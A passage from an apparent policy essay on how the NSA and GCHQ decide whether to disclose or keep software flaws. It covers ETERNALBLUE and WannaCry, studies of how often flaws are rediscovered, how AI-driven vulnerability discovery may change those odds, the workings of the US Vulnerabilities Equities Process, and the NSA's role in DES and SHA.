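### The theft of ETERNALBLUE

ETERNALBLUE exploited a mistake in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and it could take over a computer without any action by its user. The NSA reportedly used it for five years. International Business Times' *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* cites former officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*, one of whom called the intelligence from ETERNALBLUE "unreal". It also cites a warning that a target who noticed the exploit could use it in return, which would leave the whole US military exposed. If the NSA's leaders shared that view, they kept the flaw secret knowing that losing control of the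 exploit could hurt the military as well as the hospital in Ohio. This counts against the hope that the Pentagon's reliance on commercial software will make the agency cautious.

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers put a first batch of NSA tools for attacking equipment from makers such as Cisco and Fortinet on public websites. Some officials suspected an insider leak like Edward Snowden's, and others suspected that Russia had broken into NSA headquarters, but Fortune (2016) reported that the FBI-led investigation had discounted both theories. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

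After the NSA learned that the Shadow Brokers also had ETERNALBLUE, it privately told Microsoft about the flaw that the tool exploited. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, for every version of Windows that it still supported. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14. On May 12, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread to other computers. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

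WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. It might have hit many more if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" in the program on the evening of the attack.

England's National Health Service (NHS) suffered badly, though it was not a specific target. According to the watchdog's figures in HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*, the attack affected 81 of the 236 trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) and infected computers at 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled around 19,000 appointments, and five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere. Nobody knew how many ambulances were diverted. Public Finance's *NHS ‘did not heed warnings’ before WannaCry ransomeware attack* (2017) reported that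 five months later the Department of Health still couldn't say what the disruption had cost.

In June 2017 a second program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It also used ETERNALBLUE, but it stole passwords as well, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network.

### The stolen tool and the missing patch

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for "stockpiling" flaws they could not keep safe. He compared the loss of ETERNALBLUE to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, according to Fortune (2017).

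Others blamed the victims, because Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before WannaCry. The health service's technology body had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organizations to install it. The government had also written to trusts in 2014 about moving away from Windows XP and other old software by April 2015. But the National Audit Office found that before the attack the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether anyone had complied.

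WannaCry needed both the stolen exploit and unpatched computers, so each side is right about one cause. But the NSA had much more control over the timing. If it had told Microsoft about the flaw in its first year of using it, hospitals would have had about four years to install the patch instead of 59 days. Some still wouldn't have installed it, though surely fewer. The NSA would have lost several years of intelligence, and outsiders can't judge how valuable that intelligence was.

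Weaver's rule of telling the maker as soon as an agency suspects a loss also looks weaker after this case, because at best it protects people who install patches quickly. Goodin notes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that NSA officials warned Microsoft but did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. A public warning might have persuaded more hospitals to patch sooner, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

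It is also unclear whether the NSA followed the rule promptly. Seven months passed between the Shadow Brokers' first release and Microsoft's patch. The first release gave the agency reason to suspect that it had lost other tools, but the date it learned that ETERNALBLUE was among them is not public.

### Two studies of rediscovery

Errata Security defended the NSA by arguing that nobody else would have found the flaw behind ETERNALBLUE. Researchers can't test that claim for a single flaw, so they can only study how often, in general, different people find the same flaw.

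In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for RAND, a research organization. They got the exploits from BUSBY, their pseudonym for a private group that finds flaws and develops exploits for them. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection may resemble the NSA's. The group withheld another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive.

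Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone had since made the underlying flaws public. For each year, they calculated what share of the flaws not yet public at the start became public by the end. The median was 5.76 percent. For 90-day periods the median was 0.87 percent, and over the whole 14 years about 40 percent of the flaws became public.

They also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before somebody publishes the flaw it uses. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the software it was in reliably predicted how long an exploit would last, though the sample was too small to rule out a pattern. This makes Hayden's test hard to apply, because it requires officials to judge in advance which flaws will stay exclusive. A rival who finds one can also use it fairly soon, since BUSBY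 took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used software developers' own records. They examined 2,679 reported flaws, nearly all serious, in four widely used pieces of software. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
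| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In July 2017, Herr and colleagues first gave a range of about 15 to 20 percent. They also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be secret American flaws that others had rediscovered. That October they removed false duplicates, many of them created by Google's automatic testing system, and withdrew the calculation about American flaws.

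Their method misses some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw after the maker has patched it, so the records can't show how many others would have found it if it had stayed secret for five years. Some records are also incomplete. OpenSSL's list credits only one of the two finders of Heartbleed, so the best-known rediscovery is missing from the table. On the other hand, companies pay rewards for flaws in this software, which encourages many people to search the same code at once.

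The two studies give different rates mainly because they compare different groups of people. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws that they could turn into reliable exploits, and about 60 percent of these were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of these flaws other people had made public. Herr and colleagues looked for flaws that any two people had reported in open-source software, and many of those may have been easier to find than BUSBY's. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, are consistent with this. People rediscovered 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws, but 28.1 percent of those in the next tier.

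Neither study measures how often a rival intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps quiet about it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises this problem with the RAND study, and Ablon and Bogart acknowledge it themselves. They think two groups' secret collections might overlap more than the study's figure suggests, because the groups look for similar flaws in similar ways. But the overlap might also be smaller, because a group with a few good ways into a product has little reason to look for more.

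The Shadow Brokers' leak provides limited evidence about the NSA's own collection of flaws. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, and that the affected product's maker had patched it. That is a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but they warn against relying on it because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its flaws leaked.

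### How the risk grows over time

Suppose that a secret flaw has the same chance, r, of rediscovery every year. The chance that it stays secret for one year is 1 − r, and for t years it is (1 − r)ᵗ. The chance that somebody finds it within t years is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ.

The table applies this to three periods: the two years that Aitel and Tait say an agency needs to make full use of a flaw, the five years of ETERNALBLUE, and the average life of a BUSBY exploit.

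| Yearly chance, and where it comes from | 2 years | 5 years | 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7%, Ablon and Bogart's yearly median | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| 12.7%, Herr and colleagues, revised | 24% | 49% | 61% |
| 13.5%, implied by Ablon and Bogart's average life | 25% | 52% | 63% |
| 15%, low end of Herr and colleagues' first version | 28% | 56% | 67% |

With Herr and colleagues' figures, the formula probably overstates the long-term risk. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. In Chrome, people rediscovered 6.9 percent of flaws within a month but only 10.2 percent within a year. A flaw that goes a few months without being rediscovered may therefore be much less likely to be found again than a new one.

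The 5.7 percent figure, by contrast, is too low. At that rate, only about 26 percent of flaws would become public within 5.07 years. But when Ablon and Bogart followed 127 of the exploits from the date of discovery, half had become public by then. They assumed a constant risk, so the exploits' average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly chance of becoming public of about 13.5 percent.

Two things seem to explain the gap. The yearly shares varied widely, and a median gives little weight to the worst years. Ablon and Bogart also excluded some exploits from their estimate of average life, including those for abandoned products, those whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, and those whose status was uncertain. Most of these flaws had probably not become public, so excluding them makes rediscovery look more common. The right figure for BUSBY's collection is probably between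 5.7 and 13.5 percent, so the two studies disagree less than they first appear to.

Joyce's view that rivals probably don't have the same flaws is therefore reasonable for one flaw over a few months, but much less convincing for a flaw that an agency keeps for five years, or for a large collection. An agency with 50 flaws should expect other people to find about three of them a year at the lower rate and nearly seven at the higher one, and it often won't know which ones.

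### What AI does to the odds

The number of published flaws has risen sharply since AI models became good at finding them. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows 109,348 between January 1 and December 5, 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. In November 2026 there were 17,223, up from 3,009 a year earlier. A large jump coincided with Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws on its own. These figures count publications rather than discoveries, so changes in reporting habits can inflate them. For example, Linux's developers began listing thousands of bug fixes as vulnerabilities in 2024.

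If r had grown as fast as the yearly count of flaws, it would already have risen from 5.7 percent to about 13 percent. But r need not rise with the count, because the additional flaws may be in different programs from the NSA's. Suppose Windows has 10,000 flaws and outsiders find 500 of them at random each year, so that each of the NSA's secret Windows flaws has a 5 percent chance of rediscovery. If AI helps outsiders find 1,500 flaws a year instead, the chance rises to 15 percent if all of them are among those 10,000, but stays at 5 percent if the extra 1,000 are all in programs that nobody had searched before.

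It is not yet clear how AI will affect the chance that two groups find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart noted that automatic testing often finds different flaws from those people find by reading code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is changing which types of flaws people find, as well as how fast they find them. AI may therefore miss many of the flaws that spies found by hand. But if American spies, Chinese spies and Microsoft's engineers all search with similar models, they may find the same flaws more often than they do now.

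So far, attackers' use of flaws has grown more slowly than the number of flaws published. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, compares the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. Published flaws rose by 45 percent, but newly confirmed exploited flaws rose by only 10 percent, to 495. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for other flaws.

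If AI were helping attackers rediscover many secret flaws, attackers should be using more flaws before anyone publishes them. But VulnCheck found that the share of exploited flaws used on or before the day of publication fell slightly, from 29 percent in 2025 to 23 percent. That is mildly reassuring, but the period ended before the biggest increases in published flaws, and VulnCheck might never learn of a careful spy's use of a rediscovered flaw. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack also fell, from 120 days to 80, which gives organizations that patch slowly, such as hospitals, less time.

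When two groups use the same zero-day, outsiders often can't tell whether each group found it. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. One of the 90 was a flaw in WinRAR, a program for compressing files, which separate hacking groups exploited at around the same time. The groups may have found it independently or bought it from the same seller.

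An agency could now test directly whether others can find a particular flaw, by running widely available AI models on the program that contains it. If the models find the flaw, the agency has little reason to believe that nobody else can. If they don't, the agency has learned less, because a rival may have a better model and the public ones will improve while the agency keeps the flaw secret.

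## How governments decide to disclose or keep a flaw

When an NSA analyst finds the flaw in the hospital's router, a board of officials from ten departments and agencies formally decides what happens to it under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), not the analyst or the agency's director. In Britain, GCHQ decides, and someone from its protective arm usually chairs the meeting. Both governments initially presume that they will tell the maker. Outsiders can read both sets of rules but see very few of the decisions.

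### A secret process becomes public

The first American rules date from February 2010 and appear in the US government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), a secret paper that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained by suing. The rules applied to flaws that the government or its contractors discovered, or that companies or foreign allies reported to the government.

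For about three years the agencies didn't follow these rules. Daniel, the former White House coordinator, said in Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that in that time the NSA reviewed the flaws it found, but its decisions didn't reach the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, and the other agencies weren't properly involved.

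The public learned of the process through a flaw called Heartbleed. In April 2014 Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it to spy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American spy agencies, denied this. It said the government would have disclosed such a serious flaw, because it had a process "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws. No published document supports Bloomberg's report, so the denial may well be true. But ODNI didn't mention that the agencies had ignored the process for most of the time Heartbleed existed.

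In November 2017 Joyce, Daniel's successor, released new rules, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, usually called the VEP charter. The older paper had emphasized the government's own interests, but the charter puts the public's interest in security first unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It also put the National Security Council in charge of the process. The charter is only a policy, so any president can rewrite it after telling the intelligence committees in Congress.

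### From discovery to decision

A flaw qualifies for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. For the router, the process would go like this:

1. The NSA describes the flaw to the VEP's secretariat, names the product, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat alerts the other agencies.
3. They have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the flaw and whether they agree with the NSA.
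4. If they disagree, experts from the agencies try to settle the matter. If that fails, the Equities Review Board votes.
5. An agency that has a stake and loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the NSA should tell the router's maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until the government discloses it or it becomes public some other way.

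The board also has to reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using a flaw it has kept.

The NSA probably has the most flaws to submit, and it also runs the secretariat, which circulates every agency's submissions and keeps the records. This role gives it no extra vote. The board's members are the Departments of Defense (which includes the NSA), Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, plus the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. Defense, Justice, the CIA and ODNI have the most obvious interest in hacking, but the other six members could outvote them if all six voted together. Whether this happens is not public. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zetter Zero Day that nobody outside knows how many decisions are unanimous, how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones, or how many cases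 end in an appeal.

The router's maker can't appeal because it doesn't know the case exists. Civil-liberties groups objected in 2016 that nobody on the board represented the public. Defenders of the process could answer that the Commerce Department represents companies and Homeland Security represents hospitals, but officials from both departments work for the same president as the intelligence officials.

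A yearly review is also slow compared with the deadlines set by people who look for flaws to get them fixed. Project Zero, a Google team that searches other companies' software, gives a maker 90 days to issue a patch, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw, and then publishes the details whether or not a patch exists. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out plans to cut the 90-day limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The comparison is a little unfair because Google isn't trying to spy on foreign governments. But Google records its exceptions publicly and has made only five in 12 years, while the VEP's decisions to keep a flaw are secret.

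### The router before the board

The charter lists questions for the board under four headings: defense, intelligence and police operations, relations with companies, and relations with other countries. The table applies the main questions to the router, with invented answers.

| Question | Answer for the router | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| How widely do Americans use the product? | 20,000 routers, 3,000 of them in hospitals | Disclosing |
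| What does an attacker need? | Only an internet connection | Disclosing |
| How likely is somebody else to find the flaw? | Fairly likely, since a single odd request reveals it | Disclosing |
| Would defenders notice if others used it? | Probably not, because few hospitals keep records of their traffic | Disclosing |
| Will owners install a patch? | Half will within six months, and criminals can study the patch in the meantime | Keeping, slightly |
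| How valuable is the access? | It opens a ministry's cables about coming arms talks | Keeping |
| Is there another way to get the same intelligence? | None that is ready | Keeping |
| What happens if the government's silence comes out? | The maker stops cooperating, and two allies who use the router complain | Disclosing |

Five of the eight answers favor disclosure, but the charter doesn't assign weights to the questions, so a majority doesn't decide the outcome. Someone who thinks the arms talks matter more than everything else can keep the flaw secret without breaking a rule.

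Putting prices on the answers doesn't help much. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that criminals will find the flaw within a year, and that their break-ins would cost hospitals $200 million. The expected cost of keeping the flaw secret is $20 million, so the board should keep it only if the cables are worth more than that. But nobody knows what a ministry's cables are worth in dollars, and the 10 percent is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

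Even the first row is hard to assess. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft who has advised the government, told Zetter Zero Day that software makers themselves struggle to judge such risks, and she doubts the government can do better. Microsoft may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other companies have built it into medical devices or banking machines.

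The board has other choices besides telling the maker and telling nobody. It can limit how the government uses the flaw, warn only selected organizations, or inform the maker by "indirect means", which the rules don't define. For the router, it might let the NSA use the flaw against only this ministry until the talks end, while advising hospitals to switch off remote access. That looks like the best choice here, though a sudden warning about one feature of one router might lead a clever attacker to the flaw.

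### What the board never decides

The most important exemption covers flaws that an agency obtains under an agreement not to disclose them, such as a nondisclosure contract with a seller or a memorandum of understanding with a foreign government. The agency must still report an exempt flaw to the board's chair. The board's members learn how many flaws each agency has left out, but they don't vote on whether to disclose them.

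This exemption is hard to defend on the government's own reasoning. As Zetter Zero Day points out, a seller insists on a nondisclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. Such a flaw fails Hayden's "nobody but us" test, because other buyers already have it or soon will. The board therefore reviews flaws that may be known only to the NSA, but not some that several parties know about. The exemption also gives an agency that wants to avoid review a reason to buy flaws instead of looking for them.

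Defenders of the exemption argue that sellers would refuse to deal with a government that disclosed the flaws it bought, and that the NSA or the FBI would then have neither the flaw nor the chance to disclose it. That is probably true of some sellers. Under such arrangements, an agency may not even learn how the flaw works. In 2016, after paying outsiders to unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California, the FBI said it couldn't submit the method for review because it had bought only the use of it, not the technical details.

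The American and British processes each exclude flaws shared by the other country, according to SecurityWeek. If GCHQ finds the router flaw and tells the NSA, the American board can't disclose it, even if far more American hospitals than British ones use the router. The British process still applies, but it gives priority to British interests.

Some weaknesses don't count as vulnerabilities under the charter, such as a router its owner has set up badly or a device designed without security. Flaws that government researchers already intend to report quickly don't need a vote either.

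Mathematical attacks on ciphers are a harder case, because the charter doesn't expressly include or exclude them. It does say that anyone who finds a flaw in a cryptographic function that the NSA has certified or approved reports it to the NSA, which must submit it to the process. Read literally, this rule covers a new attack on AES, which the NSA has approved for Top Secret files. The rule fits less well when the method is public and only the computing power is secret. For example, the way to crack the shared primes in Diffie-Hellman is known in principle, so an agency that built a machine to do it could argue that it had discovered nothing new. No outsider knows whether the NSA has ever submitted an attack of either kind.

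The charter also applies only to flaws that the government discovers. An agency that plants a weakness, as the NSA apparently did in Dual EC, hasn't discovered it, so the wording doesn't require the agency to ask the board first. Even a perfectly run VEP might therefore give no protection against the most serious wrongdoing that critics accuse the NSA of.

### What the numbers leave out

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had fixed some of the other 9 percent before the NSA told them. Officials later put the disclosure rate above 90 percent.

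These figures show how often the government discloses flaws, but not when. An agency that used every flaw for five years and then reported it could truthfully claim to disclose 100 percent of them. The flaw behind ETERNALBLUE would count as disclosed, since the NSA eventually told Microsoft about it.

The first official count of disclosed flaws came out as the Biden administration was ending. According to a one-page ODNI document that Wyden published, the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in 2023. The board had reviewed ten of them in an earlier year and decided to keep them secret. This is decent evidence that the yearly review sometimes changes an outcome, but it also shows that some "disclosed" flaws had first been kept secret for a year or more. Moussouris reasons that at every earlier review the board must have decided that the risk hadn't grown enough to stop using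 them.

The document doesn't say how many flaws the board kept. If the 90 percent rate held in 2023, 39 disclosures would imply no more than four decisions to keep a flaw. But officials never said that the rate applied to that year, and it isn't clear how they count a flaw that the board keeps for several years in a row. The government could be holding four flaws or several hundred, because the total would also include exempt flaws and those kept from earlier years.

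It would also help to know why the board changed its mind about those ten. If it did so because foreign hackers had begun using them, the ten would be direct evidence of how often rivals find flaws the United States keeps secret, which neither of the 2017 studies of rediscovery could measure. Outsiders would learn nothing about rediscovery if the NSA had simply finished using them.

Congress has made only the reporting compulsory. ODNI must tell the intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they left out of the review and how many the government disclosed. It must also publish how many were disclosed and how many of those the makers then patched. The public figures should go back to 2018, but by early 2025 only the page for 2023 had appeared, and it had no number for patches. ODNI explained that the intelligence agencies don't collect that information,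 which is strange because the reason for disclosing a flaw is to get it patched.

*To Patch or Not to Patch*, a paper from the Washington think tank Third Way, had already urged Congress and the Biden administration to take seven steps toward a more open process. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist now at Columbia University, was more worried about the next president. He told Zetter Zero Day that the Trump administration, which had promised more hacking abroad, could decide that the government was disclosing too much and make keeping flaws secret the default, a change that would not require a new law.

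### Britain's Equities Process

GCHQ first described its process publicly in November 2018. A technical panel of experts from the British intelligence agencies looks at the flaw first. It then goes to an Equity Board, which is led by a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, and includes people from other departments "as required". Difficult cases go to an oversight committee chaired by the head of the NCSC. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, the starting position is always that disclosure is in the national interest. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that GCHQ reviews every decision within twelve months, much as the Americans do.

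SecurityWeek compares the NCSC's leading role to giving the FBI the key role in the VEP. The comparison overstates the NCSC's independence, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, while the FBI is not part of the NSA. The American board is also broader than the British one. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, praised Britain for publishing its process, but complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the people who decide seem to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community.

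Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, has a similar framework. It bases each decision "exclusively" on how best to protect the security of Canada and Canadians. The agency counts gathering intelligence as one way to protect them, so this standard is less strict than it sounds.

Britain, unlike the United States, has an outside inspector, IPCO, that can watch the process at work. Its staff visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and sat in on a meeting of the Equity Board. They found "careful, evidence-based decisions about individual vulnerabilities", which is the best independent evidence that any such process works as its owners describe. But they questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all its decisions over time.

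Reviewing flaws one at a time can understate the risk of keeping many of them. At a 5.7 percent yearly chance of rediscovery, each decision to keep a flaw looks reasonable. But if a board keeps 50 such flaws and the risks are independent, the chance that all of them stay secret for a year is 0.943⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. A single theft could also expose them all at once, a risk that doesn't appear in any one flaw's file.

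IPCO also wanted the Foreign Secretary, who is responsible for GCHQ, to see more of its judgments. IPCO first carried out the inspections at the invitation of GCHQ's director, but regulations made them a legal duty on December 8, 2022. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists this duty among several that the office has taken on with no additional funding, and the office's budget for the following year fell by about 4 percent. Like the Americans, the British publish no count of the flaws they keep.

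One decision that has become public is the NCSC's disclosure of BlueKeep to Microsoft in 2019. The flaw let an attacker take complete control of older Windows computers without a password. Microsoft thought it serious enough to issue patches even for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Weaver saw three possible explanations for the disclosure: GCHQ found the flaw and reported it straight away, it used the flaw until it suspected that an adversary had it too, or it caught an adversary using it.

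All three explanations reflect well on GCHQ, as Weaver thought. But only the first would show defenders winning an argument over a flaw that spies badly wanted. Such a case could refute the claim that joint agencies lean toward offense. Weaver urged GCHQ to say which explanation was right because he thought an adversary could learn nothing new from the answer.

### More flaws than a board can discuss

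Both processes depend on flaws arriving slowly enough for officials to discuss them one at a time. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Healey and Daniel argued that this can't last. They expect AI to find so many flaws that the United States will have to change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations, and they want to move beyond the VEP. Their experience gives the argument weight. Daniel ran the VEP for Obama and defended it in public after Heartbleed, while Healey has spent years studying it from outside. They are not hostile to the NSA, and they recall that its own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the makers to know.

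Official policy has paid more attention to repairing flaws than to retaining them. Executive Order 14409 tells the government to assess the hacking ability of AI models but provides no route for disclosing the flaws those models find, according to the June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which promotes safe ways to report flaws. In July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a joint effort with industry to find and fix flaws, which FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026) describes. The security company Rapid7 has called for an updated VEP.

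Even if AI finds thousands of flaws, the board needs to discuss only those that somebody wants to keep. *Policy Pulse* puts the number of serious flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has found at more than 10,000. If the NSA found that many with its own model, the board would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to give each one ten minutes. But most of them would be of no use to spies, and the NSA could send those straight to the makers. The 39 disclosures made in 2023 are no sign that the board was overworked that year.

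The yearly review looks like the more serious weakness. If AI raised the chance of rediscovery to 30 percent a year, a flaw that the board decided to keep in January would have a 30 percent chance of being found by someone else before the next review. Reviewing it every three months would cut the risk between reviews to about 9 percent, roughly what it is today with a yearly review. But the board would have to conduct four times as many reviews, and they would do little good if the same agencies voted the same way each time.

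Officials who want to keep flaws can cite the large number of them, because it strengthens Aitel's point that fixing one among very many hardly matters. But an agency with thousands of flaws to choose from also loses very little when it discloses one. We can't tell which side the abundance favors without knowing whether the benefit of each disclosure falls faster than the agency's loss. The flaws worth arguing over will be the ones that AI models can't easily find, because those are likely to still be secret next year.

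## Cases where intelligence agencies made public systems safer

The NSA has also made some public standards stronger. The best-known case is the design of DES in the 1970s, though outsiders suspected for well over a decade that the agency had weakened it.

### The S-boxes in DES

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, half the message passes through eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The rest of the cipher only moves bits around or combines them in simple ways, so badly chosen S-boxes would make DES easy to break.

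IBM designed the cipher but wouldn't publish all the rules it had used to choose the tables, called S-boxes. At a government workshop in 1977, IBM said the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it. Critics suspected that the agency had put a trapdoor in the S-boxes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but had not tampered with the design. The full study was classified, so outsiders couldn't check this conclusion.

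Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack on many ciphers. DES resisted it unusually well. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) showed that DES would have been very easy to break if its eight S-boxes, or substitution tables, had been random. Even putting the same tables in a particular different order let an attacker succeed with about 500 times fewer messages. IBM is very unlikely to have arrived at such well-chosen tables by luck.

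Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the DES S-boxes to defeat it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries.

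### How differential cryptanalysis works

DES mixes the secret key into the input of every S-box, so an attacker who knows a message still can't follow it through the cipher. Biham and Shamir got around this by comparing two messages. The operation XOR, written ⊕, compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. DES uses the same operation to mix in the key, so the key cancels out of the comparison:

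(X ⊕ K) ⊕ (X* ⊕ K) = X ⊕ X*.

The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing either input.

There are 64 ordered pairs of inputs to the first S-box that differ by 110100, and 16 conceivable differences between their outputs. If the table were perfectly even, each output difference would occur for four pairs. In the actual table, 0010 occurs for 16 pairs, 0100 for only two, and eight of the differences never occur.

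An attacker can use this unevenness to learn about the key. Suppose the attacker knows that the message bits were 000000 and 110100 before DES mixed in the key, and learns that the outputs differed by 0100. Only the inputs 010011 and 100111 give that result. The six key bits must therefore be one of those two strings, which rules out 62 of the 64 possibilities.

In the full cipher, the attacker can't see the middle rounds, so she has to predict how a difference will travel through them. The prediction must be right at every S-box the difference reaches. One of IBM's rules ensured that no prediction for a single S-box would be right more than a quarter of the time. Other rules made differences spread to at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Biham and Shamir found ways to skip some rounds, but a prediction still had to hold for about 12 of them, or roughly 19 S-boxes. The chance of it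 holding that long is at most about one in 4¹⁹·², or one in 360 billion. If IBM had allowed predictions to be right half the time, the limit would have been about one in 600,000.

Biham and Shamir's best attack on full DES required the victim's own machine to encrypt about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, messages chosen by the attacker. At a million bytes a second, that would take more than 35 years.

### What the NSA contributed and what it withheld

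It isn't clear how much credit the NSA deserves for the S-boxes. Richard George, who later defended Dual EC, worked on one of the NSA teams that evaluated DES. "We had to change the S-boxes," he told a security conference, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). Coppersmith mentions only technical advice from the agency, and the Senate committee's staff wrote that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions. De Meyer and Vaudenay note in *DES S-box Generator* that it remains unclear how the designers generated the tables. Even if IBM did nearly all the work, the NSA let the company protect a public cipher against an attack few others knew. George said DES had to be "as good as advertised" because American banks and the US government were going to use it.

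The NSA was also pressing IBM for a shorter key at the time. Azizi Search's *Data Encryption Standard* quotes a less redacted passage from Johnson's internal history that describes the agency strengthening the cipher "against all except brute-force attacks", which try every key. Together, the two efforts gave banks real protection from criminals while possibly leaving the NSA a way in that few rivals could afford, an early version of "nobody but us".

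The NSA had helped to protect DES, the cipher that Americans used, but its silence left foreign designers unaware of an attack that IBM had known about since 1974. Biham and Shamir used that attack and about 128 chosen messages to break FEAL-8, a Japanese cipher that its designers considered better than DES in several respects.

### SHA-0 and its unexplained repair

In 1993 NIST published the Secure Hash Algorithm, now called SHA-0, which the NSA had designed. The algorithm reduces a file of any length to a 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint, not the file, so someone who can make a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can get an official to sign a harmless contract and then attach the signature to a different one. Finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

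NIST replaced the SHA-0 hash standard with SHA-1 in 1995. The NSA said the new version corrected a flaw but didn't explain what the flaw was.

The change from SHA-0 to SHA-1 was small. Both versions split a file into blocks of 16 words, each 32 bits long, and expand every block to 80 words, making each new word by combining four earlier ones with XOR. In SHA-0, each bit of a new word depends only on the bits in the same position in earlier words. A difference in one position therefore never spreads to another during the expansion, which helps an attacker control it. SHA-1 also rotates each new word by one bit, so the positions mix.

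Three years later, two French researchers published an attack that found collisions in SHA-0 faster than trial and error, but the method gave no advantage against SHA-1. By 2005 another team had reduced the work for SHA-0 to fewer than 2³⁹ operations, about two trillion times fewer than the design was meant to require. NIST reported in 2004 that researchers had broken a weakened variant of SHA-1 but not the full version, and planned to retire SHA-1 by 2010. Researchers found a collision in SHA-1 in 2017.

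The NSA repaired its own mistake in the standard years before anybody published an attack, when it could have waited for others to notice. This is good evidence of honest defensive work, but cryptographers had no way to verify that in 1995. Even a plausible explanation would not have settled the question, because NIST gave one in 2007 for a small change to Dual EC that made the suspected backdoor more reliable.

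### Elliptic curves, AES and Suite B

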